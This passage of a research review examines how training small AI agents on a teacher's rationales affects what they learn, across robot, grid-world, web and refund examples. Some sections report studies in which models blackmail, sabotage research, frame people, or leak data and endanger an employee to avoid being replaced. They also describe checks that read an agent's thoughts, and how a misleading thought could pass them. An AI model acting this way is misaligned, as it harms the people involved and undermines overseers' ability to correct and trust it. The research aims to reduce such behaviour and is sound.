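*Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations can settle such an ambiguity. The agents were trained with reinforcement learning to choose the odd one out of four objects in a simulated room. During training, the correct object differed from the others in colour, shape and texture at once, so an agent could succeed by using any of these features. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture, while the fourth had no unique feature. The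 agent's choice showed which feature it had learned to use.

Some agents trained without explanations. The others also had to predict short explanations that software generated during training. These explanations mentioned only colour for one group of agents, only shape for another and only texture for a third. The rewards did not favour any of the three features.

Without explanations, the agents tended to choose by colour, the easiest feature to learn. With explanations, more than 85% of their choices followed the feature that the explanations had mentioned. In the refund example, this would be like training two groups of students on the same orders and approvals, one with rationales about dates and the other with rationales about prices, and finding that each group later decided by the feature in its rationales.

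A word can single out one feature even when all three always point to the same object, because the specific colours and shapes still vary. The odd object may be a green triangle in one episode and a green square in another, so the agent can learn what "green" refers to. The refund data also vary in this way. Approved orders might include a 12-day-old lamp for $35 and a 5-day-old kettle for $48, so the student can learn that the number of days in the rationale comes from the purchase date, even though age and price always lead to the same decision.

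Lampinen and colleagues varied the explanations in other experiments with odd-one-out tasks. Explanations that had nothing to do with the objects in the room did not help. Explanations of what the agent was doing helped much more than statements about objects it was not dealing with. Giving the agent the explanations as input did not help. The researchers suggest that an agent can easily ignore an input, while having to predict the explanations forces it to represent the relevant features.

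The agents produced the explanation as a separate output and did not read it before acting, so the effect on their choices must have come from what they learned during training. But the explanations were always accurate, and each condition had only three training runs. The agents also had no prior knowledge of language and learned from rewards, unlike a language model that imitates a teacher.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, obtained a similar result with language models. They trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model on the same conversations about cheese, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Before that, they had trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a commitment to affordable goods, and the other on documents that attributed them to pro-American values. After both stages, the first copy preferred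 cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

The reasons in this experiment came in separate documents, not with each example. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the documents had to explain the behaviour as a consequence of the value, because it was not enough for the two to appear together.

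A result from a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, suggests that reasons can also matter when all the demonstrated actions are correct. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) tested the model in fictional situations that gave it an incentive to do something unethical, such as blackmail. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well reduced the rate of harmful actions from 22% to 15%. Training on transcripts with equally good behaviour but more discussion of the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%. The extra instructions used to produce the second set may also have improved the responses in other ways. The study did not measure success at ordinary tasks.

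In all these experiments, training with different reasons led to different behaviour in new situations. The experiments with objects and cheese also show that the reason does not have to be the right one to have this effect. The student could learn the wrong rule just as effectively from a plausible reason that cites the wrong fact.

### Better internal representations

A neural network turns its input into many intermediate numbers, called its internal representation, and uses them to compute the action. Learning to write rationales may lead the student to represent useful facts, such as an order's age, more clearly. If so, the student could stop writing rationales after training and still act better.

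In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) tested this with language models that controlled a robot arm, given a camera image and an instruction. Before acting, the policies with full reasoning wrote a plan, the current subtask and next movement with reasons for each, and the positions of the objects and the gripper. The comparison policy learned only the actions.

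They used LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks such as putting a bowl in a drawer, and a policy with 1 billion parameters. To test generalisation, they also shifted the objects beyond their usual starting areas and added unrelated objects as distractors. Each policy made 4,500 attempts in each version. The table gives success rates in percent:

| Training | Standard | Objects shifted | Shifted, with distractors | Average |
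|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 82.0 | 61.4 | 58.9 | 67.4 |
| Full reasoning, also at run time | 90.8 | 70.8 | 68.2 | 76.6 |
| Reasoning dropout: reasoning in some examples, none at run time | 89.4 | 70.8 | 69.1 | 76.4 |
| Pre-training: first reasoning, then actions | 87.1 | 67.6 | 63.9 | 72.8 |
| Co-training: separate examples of reasoning and actions | 84.2 | 63.1 | 60.5 | 69.3 |
| Scaffolding: reasoning as input in some examples, never a target | 84.1 | 65.4 | 61.3 | 70.3 |
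| 100 meaningless tokens before each action | 79.5 | 58.3 | 54.0 | 63.9 |

The policy trained with reasoning dropout did almost as well as the one that generated its reasoning at run time, so on these tasks nearly all of the benefit of reasoning came from training with it.

Scaffolding and reasoning dropout used the same examples, but only dropout trained the policy to write the reasoning. Scaffolding raised the average by 2.9 points over action-only training, and dropout raised it by 9.0. Chen and colleagues included scaffolding to test whether reasoning makes actions easier to learn at first, and its small gain gives this idea only weak support. The small gain also suggests that removing the loss on rationales, as Sandha and colleagues did for a large model, could greatly reduce their benefit to a small student.

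Pre-training added 5.4 points and co-training only 1.9, although both kept reasoning and actions in separate examples. Chen and colleagues suspect that the co-trained policy learned the two tasks with largely separate parameters, whereas a policy that has already learned to reason has to build its actions on the parameters it used for reasoning. If so, this is a real example of the case where rationales bring no advantage because writing and acting are independent, but the researchers did not look inside the networks to check. Co-training can work in other settings, since Lampinen and colleagues' agents and Hsieh and colleagues' small language models did benefit from separate outputs.

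Full reasoning raised the success rate by 8.8 points on the standard tasks and by 9.3 points on tasks with shifted objects and distractors. From the standard tasks to the shifted ones, the success rate fell by 22.6 points with full reasoning and by 23.1 points without it. The reasoning therefore improved the policy overall but hardly reduced the drop in unfamiliar situations.

Other robotics researchers have built on the idea that reasoning is mainly useful in training. *Reasoning Without Inference Cost* (2026) describes a policy that never writes any reasoning. During training, an extra component pushes the representation of each action towards a numerical summary of the reasoning for that phase of the task. The developers remove this component after training, so it doesn't slow the finished policy.

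### More computation before acting

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can do much more computation before an action if it writes 200 tokens first.

To separate the effect of extra computation from the meaning of the words, Chen and colleagues replaced the reasoning with a string of dots. With 100, 200 or 300 dots, the policy did worse than with action-only training, by 3.8 points on average. Extra computation alone evidently did not help these policies.

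However, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the dots are not a complete substitute for written reasoning. A model rereads the tokens it has written before producing the next one, so it can use them to store intermediate results. For the partial refund on an opened lamp, the student can write that 15% of $35 is $5.25, then subtract that amount. A dot is the same whatever the model has computed, so it cannot record the $5.25. The experiment counts against extra computation in general, but leaves open whether written steps help with calculations.

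Chen and colleagues then tested policies with 7 billion parameters on a real robot arm, with 111 attempts each. Some tasks involved unfamiliar objects or positions:

| Policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Actions only | 50.5% |
| Trained with reasoning, none at run time | 60.4% |
| Pre-trained on reasoning, then trained on actions | 69.4% |
| Full reasoning, also at run time | 77.5% |

Here, writing out the reasoning at run time did help, by 17.1 points over the policy that used reasoning only in training. The lead over the pre-trained policy is less certain, because each rate has a standard error of 4 to 5 points. Without written reasoning, the arm more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. When placing something on a raised plate or pot, it succeeded in 58.3% of attempts with reasoning and 25.0% without.

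Chen and colleagues suggest that 90 simulated tasks offer so little variety that the policy could absorb the reasoning completely. The real robot's training data covered thousands of tasks, so its policy could not anticipate every plan and position. Results varied a lot between tasks. The pre-trained policy was better than the policy with full reasoning at putting a watermelon on a towel, but it failed every time it had to reach for a ketchup bottle, wrench or mallet.

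Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *R^3*, came to a different conclusion from the LIBERO-90 result using free-form reasoning. A model with 4 billion parameters looked at a table of coloured blocks, reasoned in ordinary language and gave short instructions such as "move the red block left". A separate policy, which did not change, moved the robot. The model first imitated reasoning by Google's Gemini 3 Flash, then improved through reinforcement learning that rewarded instructions matching Gemini's. The comparison models learned to imitate the instructions alone, in two cases with reasoning as additional training material. Average success rates, in percent, were:

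| Model | Six tasks with reasoning data | Five unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 50.3 | 31.6 |
| First reasoning, then instructions | 51.3 | 34.0 |
| Separate examples of reasoning and instructions | 49.7 | 33.8 |
| Full method, reasoning at run time | 55.3 | 39.9 |
| Full method, reasoning removed at run time | 37.5 | 35.6 |

Reasoning used only in training added a little over 2 points on the unfamiliar tasks, while the full method added 8.3. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning at run time improves generalisation, but only the full method included reinforcement learning. Their training also penalised very short responses, so it did little to prepare the model to act without reasoning. This may explain why removing the reasoning reduced performance more on the familiar tasks than on the unfamiliar ones.

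Two other models in the same study can be compared without the difference in reinforcement learning, because both were trained only to imitate Gemini on the six training tasks, one with reasoning and one without. They did about equally well on those tasks, at 43.0% and 42.1%, but the model with reasoning did better on unfamiliar tasks, at 34.9% against 29.3%. Most of that difference came from one task, arranging blocks in a diagonal line. The original model could already do this fairly well when it reasoned, and imitating the instructions alone made it worse at the task. The reasoning may therefore have mainly helped the model keep an ability it already had, rather than learn a new one.

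### From robots to small text agents

For an agent that reads and writes text, the best-supported benefit of rationales is that they help it choose between rules. In any kind of task, the same actions can fit more than one rule, and explanations changed what both simulated agents and a language model learned from the same behaviour. A small student can benefit this way without writing rationales at run time. But the benefit depends on the rationales citing the facts the student should use, and these experiments used explanations designed to do so.

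The saving in examples is well established mathematically but uncertain in practice, because no one has measured CoT information for a real teacher's rationales. The formula also requires independent examples, but the steps in an agent's trajectory depend on each other. The tenfold saving in the example above only illustrates the formula and does not estimate how many refund cases a developer would need.

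Chen and colleagues' results make better representations a likely third benefit, but the benefit may be smaller for language-model agents than for robots. Much of a robot's difficulty lies in finding objects in an image, and the LIBERO-90 reasoning included exact positions taken from the simulator. A refund agent receives the purchase date as text and doesn't have to find it in an image, though an agent that works from screenshots is more like the robot. The robot policies also started with little ability to reason about their tasks, while language models have already been trained on a lot of reasoning about rules, prices and dates.

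Most of the reasoning in Chen and colleagues' data was written in hindsight. For LIBERO-90, a model was given the movement the robot had made and explained why it was appropriate. The policies still improved, which shows that hindsight rationales can be useful, at least for statements such as "the bowl is to the left, so move left", which don't need the kind of long derivation that Lee and colleagues studied.

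The robot results are least useful for judging how much written reasoning helps an agent compute at run time. Moving an arm rarely requires arithmetic or comparing several documents, the tasks where an agent would gain most from recording intermediate results. Some robot policies may not even use the reasoning they write. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) tested this in one policy, DeepThinkVLA, by reversing the action named in its reasoning. The reversal changed the gripper command in only 18.8% of cases, less often than inserting gibberish did.

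Small language models may also be unable to use the extra computation well. *Replacing thinking with tool usage enables reasoning in small language models* (2025) trained Llama models to repair faulty code. Models with up to 3 billion parameters learned to benefit from a series of tool calls but not from free-form reasoning. The result was the opposite for a model with 8 billion parameters. For a small agent, looking up an order or running a calculation may therefore be a better use of tokens than writing a longer rationale.

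Comparisons between agents trained with and without rationales usually don't separate the effects of these mechanisms. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), removing the teacher's reasoning lowered a web agent's success rate from 41.5% to 33.6%, but the agent lost both the training signal from that reasoning and the computation from generating its own at run time.

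Yang and colleagues' phone agent allows a rough separation of the effects of training on rationales and writing them at run time, because its training mixed examples with and without rationales, a form of reasoning dropout. Compared with action-only training, their smallest student completed four more AndroidWorld tasks when it wrote no rationales, and another five when it wrote them. Training and run-time reasoning each appear to have contributed about half of the gain, though with such small numbers, the split could easily have been different.

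## Results on unfamiliar tasks

### What a convincing test needs

To test whether rationales improve generalisation, researchers should train two copies of the same student on the same recorded actions, one with rationales and one without. Both students should then attempt tasks or environments absent from the training data. If Sᵣ(E) is the success rate in environment E after training with rationales and Sₐ(E) is the rate after action-only training, the advantage of the rationales is

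D(E) = Sᵣ(E) − Sₐ(E)

Rationales help in an unfamiliar environment if D is positive there. If D is also larger there than on familiar tasks, rationales make the student less sensitive to the change of environment.

Suppose two refund agents learn from the same decisions at a lamp shop, but only one also learns from the rationales. On new lamp cases, the agent trained with rationales succeeds 90% of the time and the other 88%. At a shoe shop with different rules, they succeed 70% and 50% of the time, so D, the gap between them, rises from 2 points to 20. If an untrained model succeeded 35% of the time at the shoe shop, comparing the 70% with this 35% would overstate the effect of the rationales, because training on actions alone accounts for 15 of the 35 points gained.

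Few studies compare training with and without written reasoning on unfamiliar tasks. Kang and colleagues tested their student models on six benchmarks that were new to them, but all the students had trained on written reasoning. Yang and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on AndroidWorld, which they used only for testing. Rationales helped there only when the training data also included examples without rationales.

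### Thought Cloning

An early experiment, *Thought Cloning* (Hu and Clune, 2023), met both conditions. It trained agents in BabyAI, a simulated grid of nine rooms containing coloured balls, keys, boxes and doors. The agent sees only the 7 × 7 squares in front of it and carries out missions such as putting a key next to a ball and then picking up a box.

A hand-written program that can solve these missions generated a million trajectories. Hu and Clune translated the program's internal state at each step into a short thought, such as "open red door to explore". Apart from random noise they added on purpose, these thoughts were faithful to how the program chose its actions, because its state determined its next action.

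The agent has one component that writes a thought and another that reads it and chooses an action. In the notation used earlier for the rationale and action losses, the training loss is

−2 log p(r | x) − log p(a | x, r)

The comparison agents learned only the actions. The table gives success rates on new missions of the usual difficulty:

| Training | Parameters | Trajectories | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
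| Actions only | 20.6 million | 1 million | 91.2% |
| Actions only, larger network | 83.9 million | 1 million | 91.9% |
| Actions only, larger network, more data | 83.9 million | 2 million | 92.7% |
| Thoughts and actions | 82.5 million | 1 million | 96.2% |

Action-only networks did not match the network trained on thoughts, even when they were larger or had twice as many trajectories. Hu and Clune also trained the two-component network without the loss on thoughts. It reached only 65.5%, less than the ordinary action-only networks, which are therefore the stronger baseline.

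They then made the missions harder in two ways. One was length. The solver needed 84 steps on average for the training missions, and Hu and Clune counted missions of more than 175 steps as unfamiliar. The longest took over 425 steps, and a random training mission had less than a 0.006% chance of being that long. The other was complexity, defined as

(go-to, pick-up and open-door tasks) + 2 × (put-next-to tasks) + (ordering constraints)

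A mission to put a key next to a ball and pick up a box had a difficulty score of 2 + 1 = 3. Requiring a fixed order raised the score to 4, which Hu and Clune counted as unfamiliar. The hardest missions scored 9.

The agent with thoughts did better than the action-only agent at every level of length and complexity, and its lead grew as the missions became less like the training data. The differences were statistically significant over five training runs. When both agents received further training on the harder missions, the agent with thoughts again did better, except at complexity 4, where both were almost perfect.

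Hu and Clune also replaced the agent's thoughts with the solver's. The agent then performed almost perfectly even on the hardest missions, so its earlier failures came mainly from writing the wrong thoughts rather than from carrying out good ones badly.

An earlier version of the agent trained only with the solver's thoughts as input to the action component. When it had to rely on its own thoughts, it couldn't recover from mistakes. At step 53 of one mission, it adopted a wrong plan to pick up a blue box and kept to it until time ran out at step 2,880. Hu and Clune fixed this by gradually replacing the solver's thoughts with the agent's own during training. A language-model student that trains only on its teacher's rationales could have the same weakness.

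The experiment is strong evidence that accurate thoughts can improve generalisation, but its conditions were unusually favourable. The thoughts were short, uniform and nearly always true, which a teacher model's rationales may not be. The network also started with no knowledge of language, so it had more to gain from the thoughts than a language model already trained on a lot of text about keys and doors.

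### Stopping the agent after an unsafe thought

Because the agent writes its thought before acting, software can check the thought and stop the agent if the plan is unsafe. Hu and Clune tested this with three rules not used in training. The agent was not allowed to touch anything red, pick up any ball, or pick up the object its mission required it to pick up. The last rule was the hardest test because it prohibited what the agent had learned to do.

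Stopping the agent when it announced a prohibited action in its thought eliminated almost all violations of all three rules. The developers could change the rules at any time without retraining the agent. The method worked because the agent nearly always announced actions such as picking up an object or opening a door before taking them, even in missions far from the training data.

The agent was trained on thoughts that stated the solver's actual plan, and it had no incentive to conceal its own. Its action component also received the mission and observations of the surroundings as input, so the design did not force it to follow the thought. A refund agent that cites the 30-day limit but decides by price would pass this kind of check.

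### Web agents on an unseen platform

*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, by Xing Han Lù and Siva Reddy, studies small language models on realistic websites. In their method, Agent-as-Annotators, language models create training data by designing tasks, carrying them out and checking the results, three jobs that people would otherwise do.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro explored six websites as 250 invented users, including a data scientist and a graphic designer. It then wrote 3,000 tasks suited to these users, each with a hint describing a successful result. One task was to find a laboratory notebook in a shop, add it to the cart and go to the checkout. The same model attempted each task without seeing the hint, writing its reasoning before every action.

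Gemini also judged each trajectory. It received the trajectory and the hint, and had to consider whether the agent had gone in circles, caused side effects or worked inefficiently before deciding whether the agent had succeeded. Lù and Reddy kept the 2,322 trajectories that passed, which contained 16,353 steps, and used them to train a student with 9 billion parameters.

The student improved on all five benchmarks. The figures are success rates in percent:

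| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained with rationales |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena (the six training sites) | 31.0 | 41.5 |
| VisualWebArena (tasks involving images) | 28.5 | 33.9 |
| WorkArena L1 (basic tasks in office software) | 33.3 | 51.5 |
| WorkArena++ L2 (longer tasks in the same software) | 2.2 | 9.7 |
| MiniWoB (very short web tasks) | 63.2 | 69.0 |

The largest gain was on WorkArena L1, which uses ServiceNow, a business platform absent from the training data. The student completed 60 more of the benchmark's 330 tasks, and 35 of those 60 involved ordering items from a catalogue. The training sites included a shop, so this skill was probably familiar. The success rate on list-filtering tasks stayed at 1.7%.

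These comparisons are with an untrained model, so they don't show how much the rationales contributed. To measure that, Lù and Reddy trained other students with the rationales removed or cut short. They ran this test only on WebArena:

| Training data | WebArena success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| 285 trajectories, full rationales | 32.0% |
| 715 trajectories, full rationales | 37.0% |
| 2,322 trajectories, full rationales | 41.5% |
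| 2,322 trajectories, no rationales | 33.6% |
| 2,322 trajectories, rationales cut to 500 characters per block | 31.0% |
| 2,322 trajectories, rationales cut to 250 characters per block | 26.8% |

Removing the rationales eliminated 7.9 of the 10.5 points gained. The student trained without them also did worse than one trained on less than a third as many trajectories with full rationales. This fits the theory that a rationale gives the student more information per example. With 381 test tasks, each success rate has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the advantage is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

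The student did worse when trained on shortened rationales than when trained on none. A full block of reasoning averaged about 1,000 characters, so the cuts usually came in the middle of a thought. Lù and Reddy suggest that the student learned to write incoherent reasoning. The cuts may also have removed the conclusions that led to the actions, so that the student practised acting after incomplete reasoning.

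The student had not trained on WebArena's test tasks, which Lù and Reddy did not write, but it had trained on the same websites, with the same layouts and data. The test therefore shows that rationales help with new tasks on familiar websites. On WorkArena, Lù and Reddy did not test a student trained without rationales, so training on actions alone might have produced much of the 18.2-point gain.

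### The same websites in different designs

In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs based on different eras of the web. The content and tasks stay the same across designs, but the layout, code and steps required can change. For example, some old designs have the search box at the bottom of the page, and one modern version of the shop shows pop-up advertisements.

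A teacher attempted 128 tasks in all six designs, guided by plans that people had checked in only one of them. This produced 757 successful trajectories. At each step, the teacher wrote a thought, a plan and notes to remember, followed by an action. Ishmam and Marino trained students on different parts of this text, then tested them on 103 other tasks in the same six designs. The table gives average success rates in percent:

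| Training | Qwen-3 4B | Qwen-3 4B Thinking | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4 | 28.8 | 0.7 |
| Actions only | 18.5 | 12.6 | 0.3 |
| Actions and thoughts | 27.4 | 23.7 | 23.6 |
| Actions, thoughts, plans and notes | 37.7 | 27.4 | 27.0 |

Action-only training made all three models worse. Adding thoughts raised the success rate by 8.9 to 23.3 points over action-only training. The Thinking version of Qwen, whose developers had already trained it to reason at length, still did slightly worse after training on the full text than before. Ishmam and Marino suspect the cause is a mismatch between its way of reasoning and the teacher's.

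The comparison probably overstates the value of training on reasons, because all the agents had to write thoughts, plans and notes during the test. The students trained only on actions had not been trained in this format, which may explain much of Llama's near-total failure. A fairer test would have let those students act immediately.

The agents' written text also served as their memory. Their input contained the latest page and their own earlier responses, but not the earlier pages. A refund agent with this design would lose the purchase date when it opened the refund rules, unless it had written the date down. An agent that wrote only actions would have to look up the order again. Some of the advantage may therefore come from remembering facts, which a developer could also make possible by keeping earlier pages in the input.

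Ishmam and Marino trained the smaller Qwen model on actions with every combination of thoughts, plans and notes, then tested it on the newest design. The model scored 23.3% when trained on actions alone, 25.2% with notes added, 25.9% with thoughts, 29.5% with plans and 38.5% with all three. With plans and notes but no thoughts, it scored 35.9%. Thoughts therefore added only 2.6 points in these runs, both with and without plans and notes. In the main experiment, however, the same model scored 16.5% on this design with actions alone and 32.7% with thoughts, a gain of 16.2 points, so the size of the benefit from thoughts alone is very uncertain.

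Another experiment tested unfamiliar designs. All the trained students in this table learned from thoughts, plans and notes as well as actions. The figures are success rates for the smaller Qwen model in percent, from the oldest design (1) to the newest (6):

| Trained on | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Design 1 | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
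| Design 5 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| Designs 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

The student became too specialised when its training data lacked variety, even when the data included the teacher's complete reasoning. After training on the oldest design alone, it did worse than the untrained model on the four newest designs. Training on five designs raised its success rate on the unseen sixth from 23.0% to 29.7%.

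Ishmam and Marino also tested students on WebArena-Lite, a benchmark with different websites and tasks. The students trained on the full text clearly outperformed the action-only students. This is close to the test that Lù and Reddy did not run. The result favours rationales, although the full text again included plans and notes, which may have contributed to the advantage.

### Does written reasoning become more useful with training?

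*ML-Agent* (2025) trains an agent to improve machine-learning programs by editing code and running experiments. The paper compares versions trained with and without written thoughts, and tests both on 13 tasks, some of them absent from training. The version with thoughts generally did better on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. On CIFAR-10, an image-recognition task used in training, it improved the program's performance by 33.80%, compared with 13.03% for the other version. The text before each action also included reflections, a research plan and a check of facts, so this comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the thoughts from that of the other text.

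Such results don't show whether the student improved by learning to reason before acting or to choose better actions directly. *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both abilities during training. The students imitated successful GPT-5.4 trajectories that included a rationale before every action. At intervals, the researchers tested each student both with a rationale before every action and with the action alone.

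The unfamiliar tasks included two types of household chore in the text game ALFWorld that the students had not trained on, such as cooling an object and putting it somewhere. Students did consistently better when they wrote rationales. Performance improved during training both with and without rationales, and the gap stayed about the same. Training therefore mainly improved the students' ability to choose actions directly from the task and history. This agrees with the robot experiments in which policies kept most of the benefit of reasoning after they stopped writing it out.

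Liu and colleagues did not train a student on actions alone, so their results can't show whether the rationales caused the improvement in direct choices or the action labels alone would have produced it.

They did try a change that made the students rely less on direct choices. For a random 30% of the training examples, they removed the loss on the action and trained only on the rationale. This improved results on unfamiliar tasks for most combinations of model and environment. They made the same change in reinforcement learning, with these scores for a 4-billion-parameter student, where 1 is the maximum:

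| Environment | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 0.82 → 0.83 | 0.44 → 0.52 |
| ScienceWorld (simple experiments) | 0.46 → 0.49 | 0.22 → 0.24 |
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 0.69 → 0.71 | 0.61 → 0.64 |

In ALFWorld, nearly all of the improvement was on unfamiliar tasks. This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that phone agents improve when the action counts for more in the loss. The results may differ because a click needs exact coordinates, which take practice to predict, while an ALFWorld action is a short command that the student can often copy from its input.

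### Reasons for following rules

Two Anthropic studies test a different kind of reason, explaining why a model should hold certain values or refuse to do something harmful. Their main results come from models much larger than the small agents discussed above, and they measure harmful behaviour rather than success at ordinary tasks.

Kutasov and colleagues reduced Claude Sonnet 4's rate of harmful actions from 22% to 15% by training it on examples of good behaviour, and to about 3% when the examples also discussed the ethical reasons. In the test scenarios, the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The training scenarios also gave it a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it.

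The researchers obtained the second set of examples by adding instructions that encouraged the model to weigh its obligations, then removed these instructions before training. In one response, the model refused to alter performance data because this would falsify records, and proposed challenging the unfair assessment through proper channels. The model explained this reasoning in its visible response, not in a separate private reasoning trace.

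Both sets contained only responses that avoided the harmful action, and the results were similar when each had 8,000 transcripts. But the researchers generated new responses for the second set, so the two sets could differ in more than the reasons. The training scenarios also closely resembled the test, so the results are weak evidence about unfamiliar situations.

A second dataset was much less similar to the test. It contained conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, with no tools and no temptation for the model itself. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice reduced harmful actions to about 1%. Reaching that level with the scenarios that resembled the test took about 85 million tokens. The model trained on advice also behaved better in a broader assessment of its conduct.

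The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. For each conversation, Claude had rewritten the first draft of the response to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how the model should behave and why. Without this rewriting, the rate of harmful actions fell only from 22% to 19%. The rewriting could change the advice as well as the reasons, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons.

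The cheese experiment by Li and colleagues controls better for the demonstrations, because both models trained on the same conversations and only the reasons in the earlier documents differed. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed the corresponding values less strongly, so the demonstrations and the reasons both contributed.

This is good evidence that reasons can determine how a model generalises from identical behaviour. The models had 8 billion parameters, within the size range of small agents, but they answered questions rather than acting in an environment.

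Li and colleagues also tested agents, using two Qwen models with 32 billion parameters. They first trained the models on documents that explained how an AI should respond to the prospect of being replaced, then on short conversations that demonstrated the desired behaviour. In the test, each model managed a company's email, discovered that it might be replaced, and could leak data or endanger an employee to prevent this. The table gives the rates of harmful behaviour:

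| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor conversations | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Models trained on both the documents and conversations without written reasoning behaved better than models trained only on conversations with reasoning. With much more conversation data, however, Qwen3-32B reached a rate close to zero without the documents, as long as the conversations included reasoning.

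The equivalent for a refund agent would be to train the student on documents about the purpose of the shop's rules before training it on decisions. This approach would not require a separate reason for every recorded action, but Li and colleagues did not test it on small agents or ordinary tasks.

Another experiment tested whether the explanations mattered or whether any additional text would help. One version of the documents covered five bare rules, a second explained the reasons for them, and a third divided them into more detailed rules of about the same total length as the explanations. Both longer versions reduced harmful behaviour compared with the bare rules, so explanations were not the only way to improve generalisation. However, explanations were more effective than detailed rules against one failure, in which a model reinterpreted its safety rules to justify a harmful action.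 Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with explanations.

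## When the teacher's reasoning is hidden or does not suit the student

Training a student on its teacher's reasoning only works if the developer can read that reasoning and the student can learn from it. The companies that run the strongest models withhold most of their reasoning, and some experiments suggest that small models learn poorly from the long reasoning of strong ones.

### Hidden reasoning

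Many models now write long reasoning before their visible response. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, the company charges for this text but does not show it. Developers can request a summary, and can also receive an encrypted copy of the reasoning to send back with the next request so the model can continue from it. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, a post on a cryptography blog, points out that the developer's software then holds the raw reasoning but can't read it.

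Anthropic returns either a summary of the model's reasoning or an empty field, and the empty field is the default on many of its models. According to an older Anthropic guide, *Extended thinking*, a different model writes the summaries, and developers who need the full text from Claude 4 models should contact the sales team.

When the teacher's reasoning is hidden, the developer of a refund agent sees the refund call and perhaps a sentence or two about the return period. The developer can still prompt the teacher to write a visible thought before each action, as in the methods described earlier. But the teacher writes that thought after its hidden reasoning, when it may already have chosen the action.

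### The capacity gap

Researchers call it a capacity gap when a student learns less from a very capable teacher than from a weaker one. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) reported such a gap for students with up to 3 billion parameters. These students did not consistently benefit from long reasoning or larger teachers, and learned better from shorter, simpler solutions.

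The training data were solutions to competition mathematics problems. One comparison used teachers with 3 and 72 billion parameters. The other used two 32-billion-parameter teachers, one that wrote short solutions and one that wrote long ones. Li and colleagues proposed mixing the two kinds of solution in each comparison. *Teach Small Models to Reason* (2025) also reports that weak students struggle with overly complex reasoning, but it found that these students gain little from very compact solutions.

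*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) repeated the mathematics experiments with the published data and code. It also tested the students before training, which the earlier work had not done. In most cases, training on either teacher's solutions made the student worse, so the original comparison mainly shows which teacher's solutions harmed the student less.

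They also objected that the earlier study had used only training problems that both teachers solved. This is a fair way to compare the quality of the teachers' reasoning, but it discards the hard problems that only the stronger teacher can solve, which a developer would want to keep.

Kajitsuka and colleagues then ran their own comparison on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 varied reasoning tasks. They chose the 15 tasks on which the teachers scored at least 30 percentage points higher than the untrained students on average, and trained on every correct solution from each teacher. They counted a task as showing a capacity gap if the weaker teacher was better for the smallest students and its advantage shrank or reversed for larger ones. They applied this test only to tasks where training had helped:

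| Comparison | Tasks where training helped | Tasks with a capacity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters | 11 | 8 |
| Short and long reasoning, both teachers 32 billion | 10 | 2 |

The results conflict less with the earlier study than they seem to. A capacity gap was common when the teachers differed in size but rare when they differed in the length of their reasoning. So there is little evidence outside mathematics that long reasoning in itself is bad for small students. Each task had only about 100 test questions, and most results come from a single training run, so the count for any one comparison could easily change.

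The stronger teacher was much better than the weaker one at two tasks, sorting words and closing brackets in the right order. Its students did as well as the weaker teacher's students or better at every size. But it had also supplied 1.3 to 1.8 times as many correct solutions, and most of its students' advantage disappeared when the researchers kept only the questions that both teachers had solved. The stronger teacher apparently helped by providing more data rather than better explanations.

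They advise checking first that training improves the student at all, and then preferring the stronger teacher if the difference between teachers is large. Neither study tested agents, whose thoughts are usually much shorter than a worked solution in mathematics.

### An empty reasoning block

*CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2026) avoids both problems by training the student without the teacher's full reasoning. The students were two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters, that Qwen's developers had already trained to write their reasoning in a marked block before responding. They solved single problems well but failed at most tasks that took many steps. The researchers wanted to teach the models what to do at each step without changing how they reasoned.

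They compared three training targets. For the last step of the lamp refund, these would be:

| Training target | Inside the reasoning block | After the block |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | The teacher's complete thought | issue_refund(1042, 35) |
| Actions only | Nothing | issue_refund(1042, 35) |
| Actions and summaries | Nothing | "12 days old, limit is 30, so refund." Then issue_refund(1042, 35) |

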